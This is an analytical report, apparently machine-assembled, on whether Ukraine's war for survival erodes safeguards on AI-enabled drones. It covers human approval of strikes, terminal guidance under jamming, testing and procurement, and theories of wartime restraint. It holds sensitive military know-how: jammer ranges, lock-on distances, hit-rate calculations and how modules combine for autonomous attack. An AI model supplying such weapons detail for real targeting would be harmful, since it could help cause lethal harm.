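# How Ukraine trades AI safeguards against battlefield advantage in a war for survival

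## Ukraine's war, its drones and the bodies that govern them

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, eight years after it seized Crimea and began backing separatists in the east. Ukraine has fewer people to call up than Russia, and for most of the war it has had fewer shells to fire. It has tried to make up the difference with drones, and increasingly with software, including artificial intelligence (AI), that helps a drone find its way, recognise a vehicle or steer itself into one. Lawyers and engineers have long debated how much checking and human control such weapons need, and Ukraine has had to decide while fighting a war.

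### Too few soldiers and too few shells

When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, he disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article published while Fedorov was in office, cites these figures alongside an estimate that front-line units had 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30 percent. One reason to take Fedorov's figures seriously is that they were embarrassing for a serving minister to admit. The estimate of unit strength has no stated method, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

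Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has hunted Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front since 2024, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week. Wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found broad agreement that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat, and called this "an existential necessity for the Ukrainian armed forces". Fedorov wanted drone operators off the battlefield too, first by having them fly their drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by having the drones fly and fight by themselves.

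Shells also ran short, most severely in the winter of 2023–24, while the US Congress held up a military aid package. Small strike drones took over part of the artillery's work. CSIS describes crews using them against minor targets to wear down the defences around major ones, which the artillery then hits.

The danger to Ukraine has risen and fallen over the war. In the first weeks, Russian columns were driving on Kyiv. By July 2026, Ukraine had slowed the Russian advance to a crawl and appeared to be in its best position for months, although the United Nations was reporting a surge in civilian deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Zelensky sacks army chief* (2026). Any test of whether danger erodes caution has to account for these changes.

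### From improvised drones to millions a year

In 2022 Ukrainian units flew what they could get, either Chinese-made consumer quadcopters or small drones that soldiers and volunteers assembled from hobby parts. The first-person-view drone, or FPV, came to dominate. It is a cheap drone whose pilot steers by live video from its camera, usually through goggles. Most FPVs carry explosives and blow up with their target. Early models had seven-inch propellers because drones of that size were the easiest to assemble. Crews later moved to nine- and ten-inch models for more range and a heavier charge.

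By 2024 Ukraine was building nearly two million drones a year, according to CSIS. Few had much software on board, and the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones the army began buying that year equaled about half a percent of output. The government's 2025 budget for attack drones was $2.8 billion, The Cipher Brief reports, and prices start around $400. The budget would cover seven million drones at that price. Many models cost more, so the actual number was lower, though still in the millions.

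Officials credited drones with more than 80 percent of all enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. The military compiles this figure itself, and units earn rewards for confirmed hits, so a drone crew has more reason to film and report a strike than a mortar crew. Even with a generous allowance for this bias, drones would still be the main weapon of the war.

Russia has also been expanding its drone forces. In January 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, put Russia's drone troops at 80,000, with plans to double them within the year. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces neutralised more than 43,000 Russian tactical drones, or about 1,400 a day, and destroyed over 8,000 drones and missiles during mass attacks, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони у жовтні знищили понад 8 тисяч російських дронів і ракет* (2026). Some newer Russian drones have jet engines. In December Syrskyi's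 successor, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters that Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of these and called the remaining fifth "a bloody awful situation for us", as Fenbert reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026).

### What jamming does to a drone and its pilot

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying video to the pilot and the other carrying the pilot's commands to the drone. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the picture breaks up and the commands stop arriving. Other jammers drown out the faint signals from navigation satellites, so long-range drones lose track of their position.

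Jammers work best at close range, so soldiers put them next to whatever they want to protect. One Ukrainian-made model weighs three kilograms, fits in a backpack and cuts off FPVs within 250 metres when the pilot is three kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses those 250 metres in nine seconds, which is when the pilot needs to aim.

Software can fly drones without a link to the pilot. With terminal guidance, the drone's own computer steers it over the last stretch to a target that a person has usually marked already. CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, and says that crews often need one or two drones per target where they used to need eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a one-in-eight chance of success means eight drones per hit on average. If two guided drones can replace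 eight unguided ones, a guided drone can cost four times as much and still break even. The gain may well be smaller than advertised, because CSIS's interviewees included officers who want these systems and firms that sell them, and because jamming varies along the front. But it would have to be far smaller before a short-handed army lost interest.

Jamming also affects human control, because it cuts the link a pilot would use to call off an attack. Once the drone is on its own, the pilot can no longer reverse the decision to strike. As an alternative to software, both armies also fly FPVs that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. Ukraine's drone branch was fielding them by January 2025. The pilot keeps control to the end, but the cable limits range and can snag.

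### Degrees of human control

Under *human approval*, often called "human in the loop", a person must authorise each strike, even if software picked out the target. Under *human supervision*, or "human on the loop", the system strikes unless a person watching stops it. A system can also select and attack targets with nobody authorising or watching. If the person is tired, distracted or cut off and doesn't respond, a system under human supervision will still strike, while one that needs human approval will not.

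The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An FPV drone that steers itself into a tank its pilot has marked falls outside this definition because the pilot selected the target. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous, even if a person supervises it and can intervene. The directive permits such supervised weapons for urgent defence, for example of a base facing a mass attack.

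Ukraine had not defined "autonomous" in its own law or policy when CSIS made its study, and Ukrainian sources often used the word for anything unmanned, which makes announcements hard to interpret. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the robots remotely. Ground robots still almost always have a human pilot, usually connected by Starlink satellite internet, as Farrell noted in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (2026). The Cipher Brief likewise describes full autonomy as rare, with most systems under human approval or supervision.

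### Who decides

The Ministry of Defence buys weapons and approves new models for military supply through a registration process called codification. It also runs the Army of Drones Bonus programme, which gives units points for verified hits. In December 2026 the ministry raised the points for downing jet-powered drones to five times the usual number, as Laichter reported in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026). The commander-in-chief runs military operations. Both the minister and the commander depend on the president, Volodymyr Zelensky, for their jobs.

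Brave1 is the government's platform for funding, testing and promoting defence technology. Several ministries, the General Staff and the National Security and Defence Council founded it in April 2023 with an initial $2.7 million or so. Its purpose was to turn prototypes into usable weapons within weeks rather than the usual months or years. By mid-2026 it had issued more than 750 grants worth 3.7 billion hryvnias. Brave1 helps developers through combat testing and then offers their products to the military through its own marketplace, so the same organisation helps both to test weapons and to get them adopted. This is efficient, but it can also let deadlines quietly take priority over safety checks.

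The Unmanned Systems Forces are a separate branch of Ukraine's armed forces for drones in the air, on land and at sea, the first of their kind in the world. Zelensky ordered their creation in February 2024, and they were formally established that June. Robert Brovdi succeeded Vadym Sukharevskyi as their commander in June 2025. Syrskyi credited them with a third of all targets hit that month, though they made up only about 2.2 percent of the armed forces at the start of 2026. They do not command all of Ukraine's drones, because most brigades, the navy and the air force have their own drone units. A rule about who may approve a strike therefore has to apply across all these forces.

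Delta is the Ministry of Defence's battlefield information system. It combines reports from drones, sensors and people into a shared map that units can open in a web browser. Military authorities increasingly require new unmanned systems to feed data into shared systems like Delta. Foreign suppliers have complied, including the American firm Skydio, which has linked its drones to Delta. AI tools that search drone footage for targets also connect to it. Many officers therefore know only what Delta shows them about a target when they approve a strike.

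The defence ministry and the army both changed leaders in mid-2026. Fedorov had become known as minister for digital transformation, and had launched the Army of Drones project in that post in 2022. Zelensky removed him as defence minister on 15 July 2026, six months after appointing him. Thousands of people protested, and on 21 July Zelensky also dismissed Syrskyi and gave Drapatyi command of the army. Parliament approved Yevhenii Khmara, previously acting head of the Security Service of Ukraine, as defence minister on 19 August, according to China Daily's *Ukraine approves new defense minister* (2026). In late September, Khmara inspected air-defence command posts near Kyiv as minister, as Ukrinform's *Хмара визначив із військовими ППО, як посилити ешелонований захист Києва* (2026) records.

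The men involved did not attribute the fall of Fedorov, the minister who wanted full drone autonomy, to concerns about human control of weapons. Zelensky said that Fedorov could not work with Syrskyi. Fedorov accused Syrskyi of blocking reform and pressing for his removal, which Syrskyi denied. Fedorov also believed that his overhaul of the ministry's purchasing had played a part. He has since gone into the defence business and plans a company whose first investors include Alex Karp, the head of the American software firm Palantir.

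This report tests the claim that a threat to survival makes a state give up the rules and checks that prevent harm from AI for an advantage in battle. If the claim is right, Ukraine's requirements for human approval, testing, spending control and legal review should have weakened because of the danger from Russia, not just changed during the war.

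## What counts as a safeguard, and why a threat to survival might weaken it

A safeguard is a rule, procedure or technical limit meant to prevent harm from a weapon or an AI system. Examples include a pilot's approval before a strike, a trial on a test range, an audit of a drone contract and a lawyer's review of a new munition. The speed, money or performance that the owner gives up for a safeguard is its safety cost. A threat to survival is a credible prospect that the state will lose its independence or cease to exist. Ukraine clearly faced one in the first weeks of the invasion.

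It is plausible that a state fighting for survival will give up safeguards, but the argument has several steps, and each of them can fail. Many people find the conclusion obvious. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, said in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He expects the law of war to clash with that impulse every time.

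### The argument and its weak points

The argument for erosion runs as follows:

1. A threat to survival raises the value of immediate advantage in battle.
2. Safeguards cost advantage.
3. So the threatened state drops its safeguards.

Let *c* be the battlefield advantage a state gives up by keeping a safeguard, *v* the value it puts on each unit of advantage, and *B* the benefit of the safeguard, such as the accidents and civilian deaths it prevents. A state that weighs these things keeps the safeguard as long as *B* is greater than *c* × *v*. The conclusion that danger weakens safeguards assumes that danger raises *v* without changing *B* or *c*. In that case, the state gives up the safeguard once *v* passes *B*/*c*. A safeguard with a benefit of 10 lasts until *v* reaches 5 if *c* is 2, but only until *v* reaches 2 if *c* is 5. Safeguards that give up a lot of advantage for a small benefit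 should therefore go first.

The first premise is doubtful because survival can depend on much more than the next battle. A government that needs foreign votes to get ammunition, as Ukraine's did during the shell shortage, has a strong reason to avoid, say, a drone strike on a bus full of civilians. In a long war, it also needs next year's recruits to trust the weapons they will use. Danger can therefore raise *B* along with *v*, so the state may keep the safeguard. This objection is much weaker when defeat could come within days, a situation which Ukraine has also faced, because next year's aid is worth little to a government that may not last the month.

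Some safeguards take away no battlefield advantage, and the effect of others depends on the technology. Requiring a pilot to approve a strike hinders the attack little when the drone is controlled over a fibre-optic cable, but if its radio link is jammed, requiring the pilot to steer it until impact can make the strike fail. Even then, terminal guidance gives the army much of the benefit of autonomy while a person still chooses the target.

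The conclusion can also be false when both premises are true, because what a state does depends on many people. Ministers write rules, generals issue orders and crews fly drones. Crews may keep following a rule out of habit after the minister has repealed it, or ignore a rule that the minister is defending abroad. Large organisations are also often slow to change, even when the change would benefit them.

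### Four things that can happen to a safeguard

A safeguard is *kept* if the rule is still in force and people still follow it, and *kept on paper* if the rule is in force but units have stopped following it. It is *repealed* if whoever has authority over the rule withdraws or suspends it, and *replaced* if another safeguard now serves the same purpose.

Repeal is the easiest outcome to document, since somebody has to sign something. It is much harder to detect a safeguard that remains on paper but is no longer followed, because the official documents look the same as they would if everyone obeyed them. The evidence has to come from crews, accident reports, court cases or the design of the weapons. There is some reason to expect this outcome in a short-handed army. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that governments with weak militaries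 lose control over their agents and that their soldiers become more "desperate". The argument is about civil conflicts and the killing of civilians, so it is only suggestive for drone crews, although orders from Kyiv do have to reach a great many separate drone units.

Replacement is harder to judge. Suppose a ministry scraps a six-month trial and instead sends each prototype to a front-line unit for two weeks. The front has real Russian jammers, so the short trial may catch failures that a test range would miss. But it may miss a charge that becomes unstable after three months in a damp warehouse. Whether this change counts as erosion depends on whether the new procedure protects the same people from the same harm.

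### Rules that are new, free or useful

Some rules have no pre-war version to compare them with. UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. It also reported that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. Both statements can be true, since a ministry rule does not amount to a national policy. But neither describes the loss of an earlier safeguard, because no such rule was needed when only humans could choose targets.

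It makes sense to track such a rule from the day it appears. If a state adopts a new restriction that hampers its own forces during a war for survival, that is evidence against the claim that such wars erode safeguards. The evidence is much weaker if the restriction only describes what units were already doing.

War tests a safeguard only when following it means giving up a military advantage. If targeting software is too poor for any commander to trust it alone, a ban on using it alone will survive any amount of danger. The test starts when the software becomes good enough that commanders want to break the ban. The survival of a safeguard in 2023 may therefore be little evidence of whether it holds in 2026, even if its wording hasn't changed.

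Some safeguards also help their owner fight. One example is a switch that stops a drone's charge from arming until the drone has flown clear of its crew. The switch adds weight and another part that can fail, but it also keeps crews alive to fly again, so the army probably comes out ahead. It still counts as a safeguard, but the inequality above uses net drawbacks, after subtracting any military gain. An army that keeps the switch is right to protect its own crews, but this isn't evidence of caution towards anyone else.

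### Why danger might erode safeguards

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers one reason a threat to survival might weaken safeguards. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and they take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. In one of the original experiments, 80 percent of subjects preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble, even though its expected loss was 3,200 rather than 3,000. A government that has lost territory and still judges its position by the old borders might likewise gamble on weapons it would have rejected in peacetime.

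Applying prospect theory to safeguards has two problems. First, the subjects were individuals making hypothetical choices about money, which is very different from a cabinet making decisions in a war. Second, dropping a safeguard often isn't a gamble. If software makes a strike several times more likely to succeed, as CSIS found, even a very cautious commander would want it. Prospect theory makes a distinctive prediction only when giving up a safeguard means betting on an unlikely success, as when a ministry orders thousands of untested drones in the hope that they will change the course of the war.

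*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) examines why states attack civilians despite the laws against it and doubts about whether it works. A statistical analysis of wars between states from 1816 to 2003 weighed several possible causes together, and two stood out. One was the intention to conquer and annex territory. The other was desperation. In long wars of attrition with heavy losses, states grow anxious to win, and attacking civilians seems to offer a way to reduce their own losses, keep fighting and press the enemy to quit.

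*Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), a post by the political scientist Charli Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes Downes's dataset of 100 wars. The dataset gives low, medium and high estimates of the civilian deaths for each party and records, as yes or no, whether a government targeted civilians. Targeting includes indiscriminate bombardment of cities, starvation blockades or sieges, massacres and forced relocation.

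Downes also examined the British starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War as a case of desperation. Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's later book, objected that many of the blockade's effects were indirect and unforeseen, and that Germany worsened its own hunger by taking labour off farms and mismanaging food distribution. This objection weakens the case study more than the statistics. Kinsella (2008), in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, was more favourable and thought Downes had decisively shown that desperation was a cause, for democracies and dictatorships alike. But Kinsella objected that Downes treats "civilian" as a simple category when it is often disputed.

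Democracy doesn't seem to offer civilians much protection. Downes's *Restraint or Propellant?*, a study of wars between 1900 and 2003, found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. Democracies also killed more civilians when fighting wars of attrition.

These findings support part of the erosion claim, because they connect mounting losses to the abandonment of a rule in a large number of wars, and Ukraine is in a war of attrition. But desperation in Downes's sense doesn't require a threat to survival. One of the main cases in the book is the American bombing of Japan in 1944–45, when the United States wanted to win and to lose fewer Americans, but its survival was not at risk. Ukraine has heavy losses and a threat to its survival at the same time, so its record alone may not show which of the two matters. Ukraine also does much of its drone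 fighting over its own land, where the civilians at risk are its own citizens. This gives its government more reason to be careful than a government bombing an enemy city would have.

The philosopher Michael Walzer supplied a moral argument that a threatened government could use. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argues that civilians may not be targeted except in what Winston Churchill had called a "supreme emergency". *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) sets out two conditions for this exception. The danger must be imminent, so that leaders have no other means of fighting and winning. It must also be unusual and horrifying, such as a large-scale massacre, which rules out ordinary defeat. Walzer thought that Britain met both conditions when it bombed German cities from 1940, but stopped meeting them in 1942, after the Soviet Union and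 the United States had entered the war.

Bellamy rejects the exception on four grounds:

- It contradicts Walzer's own theory, which rests on individual rights, by letting the community's survival outweigh them.
- It weakens perhaps the most important moral limit on war.
- Britain was not really alone in 1940, since it had considerable help from the Commonwealth. Walzer admits that the example is partly a thought experiment.
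- Attacks on civilians are poor strategy, because armed forces do better when they direct their effort at the enemy's military. So there was always a better alternative.

The last of these matters most here, because necessity can't justify dropping the rule if dropping it wins nothing. But a few badly chosen bombing campaigns can't establish that this is true of every possible war. Brian Orend, another philosopher whom Bellamy discusses, thinks that in a supreme emergency every available choice is gravely wrong, and that an absolute ban asks too much of leaders. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's exception as narrow and consistent with the rest of his thought. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a country's enemies could invoke the exception too. That possibility is awkward because, as Bellamy notes in summarising Walzer,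 every nation at war believes that it faces a supreme danger.

Walzer was writing about what leaders may do, not what they will do, but the British case still bears on the claim that a threat to survival erodes safeguards. If danger had removed the safeguard, the safeguard should have returned when the danger receded, yet Britain went on bombing cities after 1942. Either something besides the threat was driving the campaign, or a safeguard doesn't return by itself once it is gone. Bellamy's alternative is to keep the ban on targeting civilians absolute but let leaders in an emergency accept more civilian deaths as a foreseen side effect of attacks on military targets. A state could follow that advice and truthfully report that it had kept its rule, even though the civilians protected by the rule were in greater danger than before.

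### Why safeguards might survive

States have broken some wartime rules much more than others. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, judges that twentieth-century states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, generally broke the limits on targeting civilians, and had a mixed record on prisoners of war. Danger alone can't explain that pattern, since the same states in the same wars kept one rule and broke another.

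Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, attributes restraint and escalation in the war to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. Between the world wars, governments had singled out three practices as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of non-military targets and poison gas. Britain and Germany both wanted restraint in all three when the war began. Limits on submarine warfare broke down almost at once and limits on bombing did so later, but neither side used gas against the other on the battlefield. Legro argues that services found reasons to escalate with weapons that suited their way of fighting and excuses for restraint with weapons that didn't.

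Legro compared four theories of accidental escalation across seven British and German episodes. The theory based on military culture matched the outcome in all seven. The traditional view, that armies always push for escalation, predicted escalation every time and was right in three. The cultural theory's record is impressive, but seven episodes from one war are not many, and it is easier to describe an army's culture in a way that fits when one already knows what the army did.

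Germany's handling of gas in the Second World War is the hardest case for the claim that a threat to survival weakens safeguards. When Polish defenders used mustard gas at the Jasło bridge in 1939 and killed German soldiers, the German military assumed that the Polish high command hadn't ordered it. In 1941, twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds after reported Soviet attacks, but commanders conceded only that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen and didn't pursue the matter. In 1945, with the German state about to disappear, the military gave chemical stocks priority on scarce transport to avoid giving the Allies a pretext. A depot accident that April contaminated the land for 20 kilometres around, but nobody escalated.

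Germany kept a safeguard even when facing extinction, but it probably gave up little by not using gas. German doctrine depended on fast armoured advances, and gas would have clogged supply lines, needed central control and slowed the troops using it. Germany may also have feared retaliation, since Churchill had promised to answer gas with gas. Legro has some evidence that fear doesn't fully explain restraint, at least in Britain. British chiefs of staff ignored reports of Japanese gas attacks in China while India was vulnerable to gas, and still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. The historian Frederic Brown also suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that officers didn't carry them out. If so, the restraint came from the army rather than the head of state.

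The gas case suggests a simpler reason why safeguards might last, which is that armies prefer weapons they can rely on. A gas cloud can drift back over the men who released it, and a drone that chooses its own targets may attack a friendly truck. A commander who has to send infantry in after the drones will want to know that the drones work. Armies therefore have a reason to keep safeguards such as testing and human approval, but only to the extent that these make the weapon more dependable for them.

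Threat-rigidity theory gives a different reason. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond similarly to a serious threat. They proposed that all three take in less information and concentrate control among fewer, more senior people, then fall back on the response they know best. The paper drew on existing research and reported no new experiments.

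By this theory, a threat could strengthen some safeguards and weaken others. A safeguard that soldiers have practised for years should survive because it is part of their familiar routine, but a recently introduced one may be dropped quickly under pressure. Concentrated control should favour rules that reserve decisions for senior people rather than leaving them to a machine or a junior pilot. But a senior officer who takes in less information will also approve strikes on thinner evidence, so human approval could remain mandatory yet become a less effective check.

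Prospect theory predicts gambling under threat, while threat rigidity predicts retreat into habit. George et al. (2006) combine the two to explain how decision-makers respond to threats to an organisation's legitimacy. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* separated the kinds of threat that each theory covers and found that threats had the effects that earlier work predicted. It is still unsettled when each theory applies, and a review of the research, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode et al., 2025), calls for more work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that organisations can reduce rigidity, for example with the training that airlines use to improve communication in the cockpit. Ukraine doesn't look rigid in its choice of weapons, given that it set up Brave1, but it may still be rigid about who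 gives orders.

### Two predictions for Ukraine

If the basic argument for erosion is right, all safeguards that reduce battlefield advantage will weaken, starting with those that reduce it most, regardless of whom they protect. Downes's findings and the preference for reliable weapons suggest instead that safeguards protecting other people will weaken before those protecting the user's own troops. The predictions differ for each of Ukraine's main safeguards.

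| Safeguard | Whom it mainly protects | If all costly safeguards weaken | If armies protect their own first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of strikes | Civilians, and Ukrainian troops near the target | Weakens wherever jamming makes it expensive | Lasts near Ukrainian troops and weakens elsewhere |
| Testing before use | Drone crews, and civilians near the target | Shrinks across the board as delay becomes costlier | Checks on crew safety last and checks on target recognition go |
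| Spending controls | Taxpayers and foreign donors | Weaken if they slow deliveries | Weaken early, unless they also keep bad drones from the troops |
| Legal limits, such as the ban on anti-personnel landmines | Civilians and enemy soldiers | Weaken if the banned weapon is useful | Weaken first |

Safeguards that protect Ukrainian troops tend to hinder the army less overall, because living soldiers are useful. They may therefore outlast other safeguards even if the government has no special concern for its own side. The best evidence of such concern would come from comparing two safeguards that hinder the army equally but protect different people. Suppose two checks on a new drone each delay it by a week and bring the army the same military benefit. One looks for charges that might explode at launch, and the other looks for software that mistakes ambulances for army trucks. A ministry that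 waives only the ambulance check is protecting its own side, whereas one that waives both is dropping whatever hinders the army.

Timing can also help show why a safeguard weakened. If danger is the cause, safeguards should have weakened most in early 2022 and during the shell shortage of 2023–24, and the pressure on them should have eased by July 2026. If a safeguard weakened only when better software arrived, that would point to technology instead, especially if countries at peace relaxed the same rule at the same time. Records from the time, such as orders, procurement decisions and parliamentary debates, are better evidence of motive than later interviews, because almost any official would say afterwards that they had no choice. Both predictions would be wrong if Ukraine gave up a real advantage to keep a safeguard that protected mainly other people, and followed it in practice through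 the worst months of the war.

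## Human approval of strikes: the rule, the technology and the exceptions

*Ukraine Tests AI-Powered Drones As Debate Grows Over Autonomous Weapons* (Malloy, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Ukrainian military officials were still saying that humans control lethal decisions, while developers warned that fully autonomous weapons were getting closer. Both statements can be true, because an army can keep a person in charge of nearly every strike while its suppliers build drones that can operate without one. How much the officials' assurance means depends on when in a drone's flight a person has to approve the strike, and published accounts of Ukraine's rule disagree about that.

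### Three versions of the ministry's rule

According to UNITED24 Media, the Ministry of Defence requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the analyst Gerald Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits using AI during the final stage of target interception.

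These would be three different rules. Suppose an FPV pilot marks a tank, a jammer cuts the link, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Mako's version forbids this, because AI handles the final stage. But Ukraine has bought thousands of drones for this purpose, so his wording can't describe an enforced rule. The Tom's Hardware version allows the strike, since a person chose the target. It would also let a drone hunt other drones with no human involved, because it covers only the targeting of people. The UNITED24 Media version allows the strike only if marking a tank from a kilometre away counts as verifying it in the final stages.

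All three articles discuss a drone test that the magazine New Scientist revealed in June 2026, so their descriptions of the rule may come from the same briefing. None of them gives a title, date or signatory when stating the rule, so its legal force is unclear. A policy that officials only described to journalists would bind nobody. A purchasing condition would bind only the manufacturers that sell to the ministry, and a brigade could still install its own software. A ministerial order would bind commanders, who could face discipline for ignoring it.

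The rule is probably recent. For *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Nover interviewed Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, about Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study of autonomous warfare. Bondar said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI. It had only a non-binding white paper from the digital ministry, which stated the aims of not limiting military AI and of complying with international law. If Bondar was right, any binding rule appeared after the interview. Units already kept people in charge by then, so the rule mostly formalized existing practice, and its adoption is weak evidence of restraint.

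The defence ministry opened the Defense AI Center A1 in March 2026 to speed up the adoption of military AI. Its chief executive, Danylo Tsvok, calls AI Ukraine's asymmetric answer to the enemy's greater numbers. The centre describes its approach as "human in the loop", according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), whose title comes from a remark that the question is not how to reach 100 percent autonomy.

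"Human in the loop" can mean that a person is able to stop a strike or that a person has to confirm it, so an official who promises one has not said which kind of control the army uses. CSIS applies the term to operators who can override a drone's autonomous functions, which is human supervision. Bondar used it both for a person who must be able to stop a strike and for one who gives the final confirmation. An attentive pilot can do both while the link to the drone works, but the difference matters once the link fails.

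### Who does what in an AI-assisted strike

Software can now help with almost every step of a strike.

| Step | What software can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Match the camera's view of the ground to stored images when satellite navigation fails | Set the route or fly by hand |
| Detect | Flag shapes that might be targets | Watch the video for anything the software missed |
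| Classify | Label a shape, for example as a tank, with a confidence score | Accept or reject the label |
| Choose | Propose a target | Pick one |
| Approve | Nothing, if the rule holds | Authorise the strike |
| Steer | Follow the marked object and fly into it | Correct the course or break off while the link lasts |
| Hit | Help to assess the damage | Confirm the result |

The steps often happen on different machines. A Vector reconnaissance drone, made by the German firm Quantum Systems, can find a target and send its position to a Ukrainian Nemesis bomber, whose crew carries out the attack. When an FPV pilot does every step alone, choosing and approving the target are a single action, such as marking a vehicle on the screen.

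Much of the detection takes place before any strike drone takes off. In 2022 a team of volunteers, now part of the defence ministry and known as Avengers, trained software on footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns on Ukrainian highways. The cameras became much less useful once the Russians withdrew from the north, so the team turned to drone video. It found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, worked better than one large model. VEZHA, a streaming tool in the Delta battlefield system, ranks live videos by how much is happening in them, so analysts see the fighting first. People still did most of the classifying when CSIS examined the system, but by August 2026 AI was saving analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spent looking for signs of the enemy, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Штучний інтелект заощаджує до 90% часу військових аналітиків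 на пошук ворожих цілей* (2026).

The drone's software runs on a module smaller than a bar of soap, made up of a chip and sometimes a camera. Companies sell separate modules for separate jobs, such as recognising targets or flying the last stretch. Bondar pointed out that a drone with both kinds of module could find, identify and attack a target alone, and that the army does not permit this. On such a drone, human approval depends on the software's settings, so an inspector could not tell from the hardware alone whether the drone waits for a pilot's approval.

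Developers in the armed forces give a similar account. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts. One of them, a mathematician who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard and uses the name Walrus, said that both sides could already make fully autonomous attacks but did not do so widely. Walrus expected such attacks to become more common over the following 18 months. Jack, a National Guard programmer, said that drones could perform individual tasks such as tracking and terminal guidance, but that nobody had made the whole sequence reliable at scale.

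### Approving a target before the link fails

Terminal guidance lets a pilot approve a strike while the radio still works, after which the drone steers itself to the target. The time the pilot has to approve the strike depends on how far away the software can lock on to a target. CSIS reports that this distance grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions.

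A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour might approach a truck with a backpack jammer that blocks the pilot's link within 250 metres. If the drone's software can lock on from 300 metres, the pilot has less than two seconds to approve the target before the drone covers the next 50 metres and loses contact. A lock at one kilometre gives the pilot 27 seconds, and a lock at two kilometres gives just over a minute. Better software has therefore made it easier to keep human approval despite jamming, so advances in AI do not always weaken human approval.

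To gain the extra time, the pilot has to approve the target from farther away, when it looks smaller. A truck at one kilometre covers about a tenth as much of the image as it does at 300 metres through the same lens. Jack said that the software has the same problem, since locking becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels wide. He added that good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive. An army that cares about correct identification might make its pilots wait until the drone is closer, but some would then lose the link before they could decide.

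Approval at a distance also does not cover what happens afterwards. The drone takes 36 seconds to fly the last kilometre, and for the final nine the pilot can neither see the target nor stop the attack. If a civilian walks up to the truck in those nine seconds, the strike still goes ahead. A jammer with a range of a kilometre would block the link for the whole approach, so the pilot would have to approve the target from even further away or not at all.

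### What approval costs

CSIS reported success rates of 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. These rates can be used to estimate the advantage lost by requiring human approval. If each drone hits with probability *p*, independently of the others, a crew needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. That is 6.7 drones at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent, the midpoints of the two ranges. For a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, a commander has to send 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher rate.

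These percentages deserve caution because they count a drone as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, even if it misses a particular point on it, and because the baseline may be too low. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 percent. At 40 percent, a crew needs 2.5 drones per hit, and guidance cuts that number by roughly half instead of four-fifths. Both baselines could be accurate for different units or months because jamming varies so much.

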